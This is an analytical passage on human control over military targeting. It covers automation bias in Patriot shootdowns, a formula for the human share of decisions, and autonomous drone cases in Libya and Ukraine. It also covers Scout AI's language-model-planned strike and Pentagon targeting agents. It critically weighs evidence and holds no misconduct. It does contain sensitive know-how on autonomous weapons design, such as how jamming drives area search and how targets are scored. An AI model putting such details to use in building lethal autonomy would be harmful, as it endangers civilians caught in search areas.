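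Trust in automation still played a part. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded in its summary that the military had given the systems too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets. It also criticised poor combat identification and the inability to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. These two problems matter at least as much as the excess autonomy, because a larger role is of little use to operators who have only the machine's own data to check its recommendations against.

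### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer offer a way of calculating how much of an outcome comes from the person and how much from the machine. Their formula is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action that follows, such as whether someone attacks a vehicle. The Ys are the machine's measurements, its analysis and the action it selects. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, calculated as −Σ p log₂ p over the possible outcomes. It is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. The human share is therefore the uncertainty about Z that remains once the Ys are known, divided by the total uncertainty about Z.

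The human share is 0 if the machine's output completely determines the action, because no uncertainty remains. If the action is independent of anything the machine does, all the uncertainty remains and the share is 1.

In the vehicle example, suppose that Y is only whether the detector reports a vehicle, and that every approval leads to an attack. The detector reports 5.9% of the vehicles and reviewers approve 49% of those reports, which leaves almost exactly 1 bit of uncertainty per report about whether the vehicle is attacked. Unreported vehicles are never attacked, so the average over all 10,000 vehicles is 0.059 bits. The total uncertainty, with 2.9% of all vehicles attacked, is 0.188 bits. The reviewers' share is therefore 0.059 / 0.188, or about 31%, which equals the share of approvals that are right only by coincidence. If reviewers approved 95% of the reports at random, their share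 would drop to about 5%.

Douer and Meyer also applied the formula to a simplified weapon that classifies targets and lets an operator make the final decision. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the human share fell below 20%, because a sensible operator mostly follows the recommendations of a better classifier. When the two were equally good, the share was 40–60% if both were accurate and 60–80% if both were poor. Whether the human was in the loop or on the loop made no difference, partly because the model ignores time. They conclude that a rule requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, since the person may be blamed for outcomes they had little influence over.

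The formula is useful for measuring influence, since a buyer could work out before signing a contract that the planned reviewers would hardly ever change an outcome. But it fails as a measure of moral responsibility in some simple cases. Reviewers who toss a coin over each of the 590 reports get a share of about 31%, the same as careful reviewers, because the formula measures how unpredictable their choices are, not how good they are. A reviewer who carefully checks every report from a perfect machine, and rightly approves them all, gets 0.

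The result also depends on which vehicles the calculation includes. Over the 590 reported vehicles alone, the careful reviewers' share is 100%, because the detector's verdict is the same for each. Douer and Meyer present the model as a measure of causal responsibility averaged over many events. It assumes that conditions stay stable and, in the weapon example, that operators are rational and know exactly how good the machine is. It can't show who is to blame for a particular strike, and it leaves out the commander who allowed 20 seconds per target.

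### What might help

Training is the first remedy armies try. The West Point results are encouraging, but they compare two groups of people rather than the same people before and after a course. If Horowitz and Kahn are right about how confidence changes with knowledge of AI, a short introduction could move officers from wariness to overconfidence. Practice on the task itself, with feedback on wrong answers, is easier to justify, because people who were better at recognising aircraft changed their minds less often.

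Telling operators how well a system has been tested seems to influence some of them. Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, while the young civilians barely reacted. The cadets didn't benefit in the experiment, because the "tested" advice was wrong just as often. The description would help only if it were honest and the tests resembled the conditions of use.

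A staff can also make reviewers look at the evidence and commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Both aircraft experiments used this order for every participant, so neither measured how much it helped. In a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Romeo and Conti report that the most effective designs get people to engage critically with a recommendation and verify it independently. Having the machine explain its recommendation is less dependable, because explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

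None of these experiments tested a forced delay, in which the "approve" button stays inactive for a time. The case for it is strongest with fixed targets such as the school in Minab, provided that reviewers use the time to look up a website or a newer satellite picture. A one-minute delay on each of the 590 vehicle reports would add up to almost ten hours, and the Patriot crew had only a minute in total. That crew needed help earlier, from narrower criteria for what counts as a missile and a working link to someone who knew that a Tornado was on its way home.

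## Engaging a target without a further human decision

In the previous section's cases, a person had to approve each attack, even if they had only a minute to think. An autonomous weapon system attacks without that approval.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described how such weapons work in a 2021 statement, which Rešlová reproduces in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The weapon carries a "target profile", a general description of a type of target, and is triggered when something in its surroundings fits the profile. The user does not choose the particular target or the exact time and place of the strike.

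### What must hold before the weapon strikes

In general terms, such a weapon strikes when five conditions hold at once. People settle most of them in advance, some of them years before the mission.

| Condition | Who settles it, and when | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon is active | An operator, by launching it or switching it on | The crew leaves it in automatic mode while friendly aircraft return |
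| It is within its limits of area and time | Planners, before the mission | The weapon's estimate of its own position is wrong |
| Something matches its target class | Developers, when they train or program the classes, and operators, when they choose among them before launch | A timber lorry looks like a launcher |
| The score passes the confidence threshold | Developers and testers, often long before the mission | The ground differs from the training images, so the score means less |
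| No rule stops the attack | Commanders and lawyers, who list protected places beforehand, and a supervisor, if there is a working link | The map lacks a new school, or the link is down |

Suppose the aircraft in the wooded valley is allowed to attack launchers inside a box of 4 square kilometres between noon and 12:30. At 12:07 its camera detects a long vehicle under some trees. The vehicle's score is 0.86, above the threshold of 0.8, and the map shows no protected building within 200 metres, so the aircraft fires. Nobody decided at 12:07 to attack that vehicle. A developer had set the threshold months earlier, and a planner had drawn the box that morning. If the vehicle had been just outside the box, the aircraft would not have attacked it, even if it was a launcher.

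A commander who personally approves a strike can look at the nearby farmhouse and judge whether destroying the launcher is worth the risk to the family inside. The five conditions don't cover that judgement, so someone has to make it before launch for every place in the box where a launcher might appear, or replace it with a crude rule such as the 200-metre rule.

The area limit also depends on accurate navigation. An aircraft with a wrong position estimate searches the wrong area, and its software detects no violation. A time limit is more reliable because a clock needs no outside signal.

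### Four kinds of weapon

Weapons differ in how much these conditions leave open at launch.

| Kind | Examples | What people choose | What they leave to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of a ship or base | Phalanx, Aegis in automatic mode | Where the system stands, when it is on, and what counts as a threat | Which incoming object to fire at, and when |
| Search for radars | Harpy | The area, the launch time and the types of radar | Which radar to hit, and when |
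| Terminal guidance | "Last mile" drones | The particular target | Steering onto it |
| Area search for people or vehicles | Kargu-2 and V2U, as some reports describe them | The area, the target class and the threshold | Whether anything there is a target, which one to hit, and when |

Phalanx is a ship's gun with its own radar, and Aegis is the combat system that runs the radars and missiles on many American warships. In automatic mode, both can fire at an incoming missile without waiting for the crew to approve the target. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and appears 15 km away will arrive in 50 seconds, so a crew that discusses it first may fire too late. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology cites an estimate that 89 countries use automatic air defences.

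These weapons have a fairly easy recognition task, since few harmless objects fly at a warship at that speed. The crew is also present and can switch the system off. Friendly aircraft are still at risk, and Patriot batteries shot some down in 2003 even though crews made the decision to fire. Armies have used similar automation on land. Israel uses fixed uncrewed guns to defend its border, and South Korea has tried them. Such guns can aim and fire automatically at approaching people or vehicles, but their recognition task is harder because walking towards a fence is far less distinctive than flying at a ship at nearly the speed of sound.

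The Harpy, which the first section described as arguably autonomous by the American definition, can wait over an area for up to nine hours and dives onto any radar whose signals match. Radar crews often switch off their sets to hide, and a munition that waits can strike when they switch them back on. The match is fairly reliable because, as the drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge, a child walking down the street won't be carrying a high-powered radar. But the signal doesn't show whether people live next to the radar, and a quiet road nearby can fill with traffic during the nine hours.

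Terminal guidance can use much more advanced software than the Harpy's, such as a neural network that follows a moving lorry through smoke, but it leaves less of the decision to the software because a person has already picked out the lorry. The main risk is that the software loses the lorry and locks onto something else.

In an area search for vehicles or people, the machine has to determine whether a target is there. According to a 2022 briefing by the Parliamentary Office, the British Dual Mode Brimstone missile can search a pre-programmed area for vehicles and strike them. The missile was first used in combat in Afghanistan in 2009, but crews may not have used the search mode then. The Office also called reports of uncrewed offensive weapons firing without human authorisation "rare and contested". Such reports have since become more frequent, though people still dispute the details.

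### How jamming leads from terminal guidance to area search

The pilot of a small attack drone usually watches its video and steers it by radio. Troops put jammers on the vehicles and in the trenches that drones attack, so the link tends to fail in the last stretch of the flight, when steering matters most.

Terminal guidance avoids this problem if the pilot can select a target before losing the link. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the success rate of ordinary drone strikes at around 10–20% and that of drones with autonomous navigation at around 70–80%. The autonomous drones succeed more often because they need neither a steady link nor a very skilled pilot. Ukrainian forces expect them to land within a "reasonable radius" of the aim point, so the strikes are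 not especially precise.

Stronger jamming can defeat this solution too. Suppose a pilot can recognise a lorry on the screen from 1 km away. If the jammer cuts the link 500 metres from the lorry, a drone flying at 20 metres per second gives the pilot 25 seconds to select it. If the jammer reaches 3 km, the pilot loses the picture 2 km before the lorry becomes recognisable. Coordinates would be enough to attack a bridge, but a lorry moves, so the army has to call off the attack, find another way to keep the link, or let the drone look for a lorry by itself.

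Some drones instead keep the link through an optical fibre that unreels behind them. Radio jamming does not affect the fibre, so the pilot stays in control to the end. However, the fibre limits range and adds weight, and it does not remove a second pressure towards autonomy, which is that pilots have themselves become prime targets in Ukraine, as Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times article. Jamming therefore gives armies a strong reason to try area search, but they still have an alternative.

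The step from terminal guidance to area search can also be technically small. Software that recognises a lorry well enough to follow it can recognise one in the first place. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that a weapon can gain capabilities through a software update a week after an army buys it, while military rules and purchasing are designed for equipment that doesn't change.

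### How limits on area and time reduce mistakes

Suppose a drone searches 4 square kilometres of farmland for launchers. There are 5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and the software mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for launchers. Then:

expected false matches = area × vehicles per square kilometre × false match rate = 4 × 5 × 0.02 = 0.4

Ten such searches would produce four false matches on average. A search of 1 square kilometre would produce 1 × 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 false matches on average, or one in ten searches.

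Time has the same effect, because vehicles come and go. Suppose as many new civilian vehicles enter the area in half an hour as were there at the start.

| Area searched | Duration | Civilian vehicles seen | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 square km | One quick pass | 5 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 square km | Half an hour | 10 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 4 square km | One quick pass | 20 | 0.4 | 33% |
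| 4 square km | Half an hour | 40 | 0.8 | 55% |

The last column assumes that mistakes about different vehicles are independent. A drone that destroys itself when it attacks can act on only one false match, but a group of these drones can act on several.

A smaller box makes the weapon more discriminating only if someone knows where to look. Suppose there is one launcher somewhere in the 4 square kilometres and the software recognises 80% of launchers. Searching the whole area gives, on average, 0.8 launchers found and 0.4 false matches, a ratio of two to one. Searching a quarter of the area picked at random gives 0.2 and 0.1, the same ratio. If a reconnaissance flight has placed the launcher in one square kilometre, searching there gives 0.8 and 0.1, or eight to one.

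The calculation also depends on the density of vehicles and the false match rate in the search area, and the people launching the weapon may not know either. At the 2% false match rate that testers measured, a search of 4 square kilometres in a town with 100 vehicles per square kilometre would give eight false matches. If the rate on unfamiliar ground is 10% instead, the farmland search gives two. Even a correct vehicle count goes out of date during a ten-minute approach flight, since a car at 30 km/h covers 5 km in that time.

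### Reported cases

A drone leaves much the same crater whether it strikes autonomously or under remote control, so most of the evidence about area search comes from wreckage and from people with a stake in whether the strike was autonomous.

#### Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo, described its use after the government in Tripoli began an offensive against Khalifa Haftar's forces on 27 March 2020. The panel wrote that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating troops. These systems had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, which the panel called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

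That passage does not establish that a robot chose to kill anyone, although it set off headlines about the first robots to do so. The panel described weapons able to attack without a link to an operator, which does not show that they did. It listed remotely piloted drones and loitering munitions together, joined by "or", and gave no date, place or victim for any Kargu-2 strike. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) noted that the panel did not specify whether anyone had died.

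The panel used the phrase "significant casualties" for Pantsir air-defence systems that the drones and munitions had defeated. The Verge's article on the affair, which Rešlová also reproduces, applied the phrase to Haftar's troops.

Experts read the passage differently. Kallenborn thought it heavily implied that the Kargu-2 had used machine learning to attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the drone could work autonomously but said "we don't necessarily know if it was" used that way in Libya. He added that howitzers and long-range missiles were also used in the fighting, so it is hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

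The manufacturer, STM, has given conflicting accounts. It had described the Kargu as using machine learning to select and engage targets, according to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*. After the UN report appeared, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, as Shephard Media reported in *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). Neither statement is worth much, because STM had reason to exaggerate the drone's abilities when marketing it and to play them down after the report. The Kargu-2's presence in Libya is fairly well established, because the panel listed it among Turkish transfers that broke the embargo, but no public evidence shows that one of them chose and killed a person.

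The panel's list of arms transfers also includes a Harpy, which attracted far less attention although the autonomy of its design is much clearer.

#### The ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a Ukrainian test from about two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* (2026), ten quadcopters were to fly 3–5 km in about ten minutes and then switch to a "Terminator mode", in which their software searched for targets. The operators had no video and no connection to the drones. Piloted drones sent to check the result afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's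 *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

This account is more direct than any from Libya, since it comes from someone in the industry who describes a deliberate attack in which no human selected the target. But Kokhanovskyy is its only named source, and Small Wars Journal reports that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Nobody has published drone logs, pictures or the name of the unit.

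The ten drones reportedly hit perhaps three targets, and it is unclear whether the others missed, crashed or hit something the inspection didn't find. With no video from the attack, the later flight could show that soldiers were dead but could hardly show which weapon had killed them, because artillery and piloted drones were also killing people in the area. Kokhanovskyy's statement that "everything will be dead" is hard to reconcile with such a small result.

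As a co-owner of the drone company Aero Center, Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the story. The project has stalled since the test because of Ukrainian restrictions, and other officials at the event said the government was discussing with companies how to loosen them. One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop, but that doesn't follow if the restrictions stopped the project. On the other hand, the disclosure embarrassed a government that officially does not field such weapons, so the embassy event is less likely to have been meant to promote Kokhanovskyy's claim. The test probably took place in some form, but the evidence for the deaths is one person's account.

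#### Russia's V2U

The V2U is a Russian attack drone that Ukraine's military intelligence described in June 2025, after it appeared on the Sumy front. The agency said its key feature was the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The V2U contains a Chinese minicomputer built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small processor for robots and cameras. Russian forces have reportedly flown it in groups of two to about six (Long War Journal, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*).

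Wreckage shows that the V2U drone has only one satellite navigation module, and it probably finds its way partly by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* reports that it also had a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator. Such a modem could carry video to a human controller and commands back, although its presence does not prove that anyone used it that way. The drone could therefore have had a human in the loop, at least where there was mobile coverage.

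In September 2025, Ukrainian media reported that the V2U now flew without any communication and had attacked people, including at a market. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) lists this as an AI incident, but its summaries are machine-written and do not explain how anyone established that software had selected the market. If a person set the market as the destination, the drone chose only whom to hit there.

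The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* was more sceptical about Russian and Ukrainian drones in general. It found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and generally needed some communication. This judgement covered the whole field, so it allows for exceptions such as the later V2U.

#### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

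On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told Kramer that people had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station and that, once close, it chose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall before reaching its target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes it as failing to get around a building.

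The evidence is better than in the other cases. Investigators found drones with cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for remote control. The Russian exile outlet Meduza, in its account of the article, adds that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Officials said the computer was unencrypted, so they could read the terrain pictures the drone used for navigation and the code listing the kinds of object it would attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was a Jetson Orin.

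All of this comes from one side in the war, except Nvidia's confirmation, which covers the identity of the computer but not what its software did. Kramer's colleagues photographed the computers of two other drones that had not exploded, and Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the fatal one. The code can show that a drone was able to recognise propane tanks, but establishing that it had picked one would require a record of its last seconds.

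If the Ukrainian account is right, people in the Russian military chose to attack a gas station in a city, where anyone could expect civilians, and the drone crashed because it failed to fly round a building. On that account, the three deaths did not result from software mistaking the victims for soldiers, and a drone with perfect target recognition could have crashed in the same way. If this one had worked as intended, it would have hit a propane tank and might have killed more people. People therefore made the most serious decision, although the headline of Kramer's article describes the drone as "guided entirely by AI".

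The case falls between terminal guidance and area search. A person selected the gas station, and the machine apparently selected a part of it. That left the machine much less choice than the "Terminator" drones reportedly had, but more than a drone has when a pilot marks one tank on a screen.

#### Claims to be the first

| Claim | What counts against it |
|---|---|
| The test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar was the first publicly reported use of such weapons against people (Small Wars Journal, if the test is confirmed) | The UN panel's report on Libya was public in 2021, however ambiguous it was |
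| Fully autonomous drones killed soldiers for the first time in that test (New Scientist) | There is only one named source, and reports from 2023 already had Ukrainian drones choosing vehicles to attack |
| Zaporizhzhia saw the first civilian deaths from a Russian drone with AI targeting (The Insider) | The press reported an earlier V2U attack on a market, though not clearly any deaths |
| Zaporizhzhia saw the first deaths Russia inflicted without a human in the loop (Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026)) | Landmines kill without a human in the loop too |

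The 2023 reports that dev.ua mentions concern vehicles, not infantry, but military vehicles usually have people in them. The first weapon to select a soldier on foot as a target might therefore not have been the first to kill a soldier.

The most careful claim came from Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, who told Kramer that Zaporizhzhia would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with a self-targeting system. This claim covers only documented cases, civilian deaths and Russian drones, and the hardware and code give it some support. Other outlets made wider claims by dropping those limits as they shortened the story. Nobody can date the first autonomous killing without deciding whether mines and radar-seeking munitions count, and armies that used such weapons successfully had no need to announce it.

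### The military case and the replies

Speed is the oldest argument for autonomous engagement, and it is very hard to rebut for missile defence. If a missile will hit a ship in 50 seconds, the ship gains nothing from a rule that makes its crew approve each shot. The argument is weaker for a drone that hunts lorries. A lorry may drive off within minutes, but a person can check a picture of it in seconds, so the delay comes mostly from bad communications. Speed also creates a risk of escalation. The Parliamentary Office describes a wargame by the RAND research institute, set in a conflict between states including the United States and China, in which widespread AI and autonomous systems could lead to unintended escalation, partly because decisions were made faster.

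Jamming is a better argument for area search, because it cuts off the picture a person would have looked at. The rise in success from 10–20% to 70–80% does not directly support area search, because CSIS measured the benefit of autonomous navigation, which an army can have while a person still chooses the target. Supporters would need to show what area search adds beyond terminal guidance and fibre, and the only combat figure these reports give for it is the Bakhmut account of three possible targets for ten drones.

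Autonomy could also reduce the danger to operators. A pilot has to stay within range of the drone, often near the front, and reveals their position by transmitting. If the drone needs no pilot, a smaller crew can launch it and leave immediately. Critics reply that soldiers who risk less may use force more readily, and that people in the search area face the same danger or more. Troops from the side that launched the drone may be in that area too. In a 2020 survey of Australian military personnel cited by the Parliamentary Office, 30% were unwilling to deploy alongside robots that decide how to use lethal force in a set area without direct human oversight.

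Some experts go further and argue that law should one day require weapons to have AI, because an artillery shell lands on its aim point even if someone has walked there, while a drone with a camera can at least call off its strike. Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, set out a similar argument in a 2013 report. If machines could follow the law of war better than soldiers actually do in battle, armies might have a duty to use them. The comparison with artillery is persuasive where a drone replaces a shell that an army would have fired at the same place anyway, but it fails where the drone makes a new attack possible. No gunner would fire at 4 square kilometres of farmland in the hope that a launcher was somewhere in it.

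Armies seem to find the military case convincing. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said its forces were testing self-targeting systems in Russian-occupied Crimea. Systems from six of seven companies passed a large Ukrainian test of drones that detect and strike moving ground targets, according to the OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026). The summary does not mention false matches or whether an operator has to confirm the target.

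### The objections and the replies

The ICRC worries most that users cannot foresee and limit what an autonomous weapon will do, and it expects machine learning to make this worse. Kallenborn cited research in which changing a single pixel in an image completely changed what the software recognised. Defenders answer that users don't have to predict every calculation if they restrict the consequences. The ICRC acknowledged in 2021 that armed forces mostly used such weapons against certain military objects, for short periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. The defenders have a good answer for weapons used within those limits, but it doesn't cover drones over a city. The ICRC also saw military interest moving towards larger areas, longer missions and less supervision.

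The person who sent a drone without a link also cannot call it back if the soldiers below surrender or a bus stops beside the launcher. Supporters can point out that nobody can recall a shell or a bullet either, and that the Tomahawks of 1991 had the same limitation. But a shell lands within a minute or two of the decision to fire, whereas the Ukrainian quadcopters reportedly flew for ten minutes before they began to search, and a Harpy may wait for nine hours. The longer the interval, the less the original decision reflects what is there when the weapon strikes. A short time limit answers much of this objection, but it also rules out the long waits that make such munitions useful.

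Small Wars Journal warns that investigators may also find it harder to establish what happened, because there may be no operator's log or video. The drones in Zaporizhzhia are a partial exception. Their unencrypted computers held a list of target classes, which is more than anyone could learn from the remains of a drone with a human pilot. Russia could prevent this by encrypting the computers in future drones. An army that wanted to check its own attacks could have its drones record what their sensors detected and which targets they matched, but without a link to transmit the record, it would usually be lost in the explosion.

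Critics object to autonomous attacks on people partly because recognition software cannot reliably tell who is a lawful target. Supporters reply that frightened or angry soldiers also kill people who are surrendering, and that a machine might one day do better. Some critics also think it an affront to human dignity for a machine to decide who dies, however accurate it is. But it is not clear that a soldier killed by a drone that chose its target suffers a greater indignity than one killed by a mine or an unseen gunner.

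The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons from attacking people directly but lets some of them attack military objects. Such a rule would ban a drone that hunts infantry but could allow the Harpy, and it would remove the hardest recognition problems. It would give less protection to people inside vehicles, because a drone allowed to attack only lorries will still kill the driver if it mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher.

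Ukraine reportedly has a similar restriction, though accounts of it differ. Tom's Hardware and dev.ua describe a ban on letting AI make the final decision to target people, while Small Wars Journal describes a ban on any use of AI in the final stage. The second version is hard to reconcile with the widespread use of last-mile guidance in Ukrainian drones.

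## Joining the decisions in one system

In the wooded valley, an air force could use three separate programs to choose the route, recommend the target and engage it. A planner would approve the route before take-off, and an analyst would look at the picture before anyone fired. If engineers join the programs, the output of each becomes the input of the next, and a person gives only one instruction, at the start. The aircraft then flies to the valley, finds a long vehicle under some trees, plans a second route to get a better look and attacks.

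People then have to write that instruction before they know what the system will find. "Destroy the launcher in the valley" is clear if the valley contains one launcher. If it contains two, and an ambulance has stopped beside the nearer one, the software has to choose using its own rules and weights. The steps also begin to affect one another in flight, because a possible match can change the route, which changes what comes into the camera's view next.

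Jamming, a shortage of pilots and cost all give armies reasons to join these decisions in one system. CSIS found that autonomous navigation lowers the cost of a strike in Ukraine because forces lose fewer drones and repeat fewer missions.

An army can join most of the steps and still leave the engagement to a person. On 13 January 2026, one operator at a military range in Florida used software from the company Auterion to send three armed drones against three targets, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force, while the software handled navigation, formation flying and terminal guidance, Defense and Munitions reports. Nordic Defence Sector reports that Sweden has bought a pair of Danish drones, one to find and track targets and one to strike them,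 linked by the manufacturer's software. The buyer can set up such a link to pass through a person or go straight from drone to drone.

### Scout AI's typed command

In February 2026 Scout AI (2026), an American startup, released a film of a ground vehicle and several drones carrying out a strike from a typed order. A typical order in its demonstrations is to destroy a blue truck 500 metres east of an airfield and send confirmation. According to TechSpot's summary of a WIRED report, the company's software, Fury, used a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to plan the mission and delegate parts of it to models of around 10 billion parameters on the vehicle and the drones. Those smaller models commanded the software that drove and flew the machines. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and launched the drones, and one of them blew up an unarmed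 truck.

With an order like that, the person chooses the target and the system works out nearly everything else, including each machine's tasks, the timing, which drone strikes and how to check the damage. By the American definition, this looks like a semi-autonomous weapon, even though software plans and runs the whole mission. If the commander typed a slightly different order, to destroy any truck near the airfield, the weapon would probably count as autonomous.

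TechSpot writes that the system struck without human intervention in real time. The company says that Fury submitted its plan to the commander for approval before starting, and that it kept a human "in the loop for supervision". Both accounts can be true if someone approved the plan and then watched, which would put that person on the loop during the strike. The plan could also change after approval. When one drone identified the truck, Fury redirected the other machines and worked out the next steps by itself.

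The film shows one success, and neither account gives the number of attempts. A single truck in a test area is also easy to find from a description. If there had been two blue trucks, the software would have had to determine which one the commander meant. The company expects to need at least another year of development before the system is ready for use.

### The Pentagon's Agent Network

Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced on 25 June 2026 according to MeriTalk, leaves out the last step, engaging targets. Its agents are programs that work through a series of actions to complete a task. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the official announcement from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), says the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within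 seconds". It adds that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

People therefore give these agents an ongoing job instead of a single mission. The system decides what deserves attention, when to raise it and which options to present, and people make the final choice. Agent Network builds on the technology underlying Maven. Maven's users can compare nearby aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. To compare the danger to civilians, a commander would need to see that on the screen too.

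The significance of the denial depends on what "select" means. Suppose the agents go through 2,000 detections and present three. The commander selects one of the three, but the agents have already ruled out the other 1,997. The denial can be accurate in the sense used by the Pentagon's directive, because a person decided on every attack. But it would be wrong to conclude that people had considered the detections the agents ruled out.

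The announcement promises rigorous testing but contains no results. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an intelligence security official from outside the programme said that many defence offices were starting to use agents, and that tracking each one's performance was a major challenge. This challenge matters more for agents that scan all the time than for a program someone opens to answer a question. If an agent stops reporting one type of vehicle after an update, the only sign commanders will see is fewer options.

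### The Swedish drone that ranked its targets

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a test range in Karlskoga, Sweden, detected several objects, rated an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. People had defined the mission and its limits and pressed a button to start it, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), and a pilot stood by but did not step in. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported in September that the drone relied on a map that people had drawn. NATO's backing was indirect, through its accelerator for new technology, which chose the software's developer, Scaleout, as one of its innovators for 2025, according to Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*.

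How much the drone decided depends partly on that map. If the map marked only the area where the drone could attack, the drone had to find and choose the target itself, but it had much less to find if the map marked where the vehicles stood.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes how the software chooses which object to pursue. People set the criteria for each mission, and a formula scores each object using what the drone detects, how often it has detected the object and the confidence level of the detection. The drone pursues the object with the highest score. If it loses sight of that object, it flies to the last known position and searches again.

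The scores change during the flight. Suppose, using a simplified formula, that an engineering vehicle is worth 4 and a launcher 5, and that the drone multiplies each value by its confidence in the identification. At first it is 90% confident of the engineering vehicle and 60% confident of the launcher, so the scores are 3.6 and 3.0. Then the fog thins and its confidence in the launcher rises to 80%, which raises the launcher's score to 4.0 and makes the drone switch targets. An officer using a decision-support system would read the top entry first, whereas this drone attacks it.

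The published accounts differ on some basic points. Scaleout names a different drone from InternetUA and lists launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles as its targets, so the two may describe different flights at the same range. Scaleout's account also opens with a scene in which the drone has no network connection, while InternetUA reports that the link held throughout the exercise. A test with a working link can show that the drone needs no instructions to choose a target, but not what happens when someone jams the drone and the pilot can't call it back.

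### How a group of drones divides the work

Sweden's defence minister announced in January 2025 that Saab had been developing a way for one soldier to control up to 100 small drones, according to Janes. A soldier can't direct that many one at a time, so software has to divide the work among them. Helsing, a European defence company, has a program that generates the plan for a whole swarm, and its co-chief executive told Janes the aim was "less operators and more drones".

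Take two drones and two search areas, each containing one launcher. The table shows the chance that each drone would find it.

| | Area 1 | Area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Drone B | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Drone A does best in area 1. If it goes there, B has to take area 2, and the pair finds 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 launchers on average. If A goes to area 2 instead, the pair finds 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. A's chance of finding a launcher drops by 0.1, but B's rises by 0.5. A program that assigned A to its best area first would miss the better plan.

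With three drones and three areas there are six possible plans, and with ten of each there are more than 3.6 million. Standard methods find the best plan without trying them all. As with routes, which plan is best depends on what people chose to count. If they value a launcher in area 1 more than three times as much as one in area 2, the best plan is again to send A to area 1.

The calculation also determines which machine encounters which object, although no person chose these pairings. Suppose the timber lorry is parked in area 1. Drone A would mistake it for a launcher 2% of the time, and drone B, with its poorer camera, 10% of the time. Sending B there instead of A adds 0.4 to the expected number of finds but makes the driver five times as likely to come under attack. The formula leaves out this added risk because it counts only finds. To keep A in area 1, someone would have to set the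 penalty for a false match above the value of five finds and give the planner the likely locations of lorries.

Drones that lose contact may also calculate from different information. Scaleout's software stores each drone's detections and shares them when a radio link is available, so one drone may lack another's detections for a while. If A and B both search area 1 and their misses are independent, they have a 97% chance of finding the launcher there, but no drone searches area 2.

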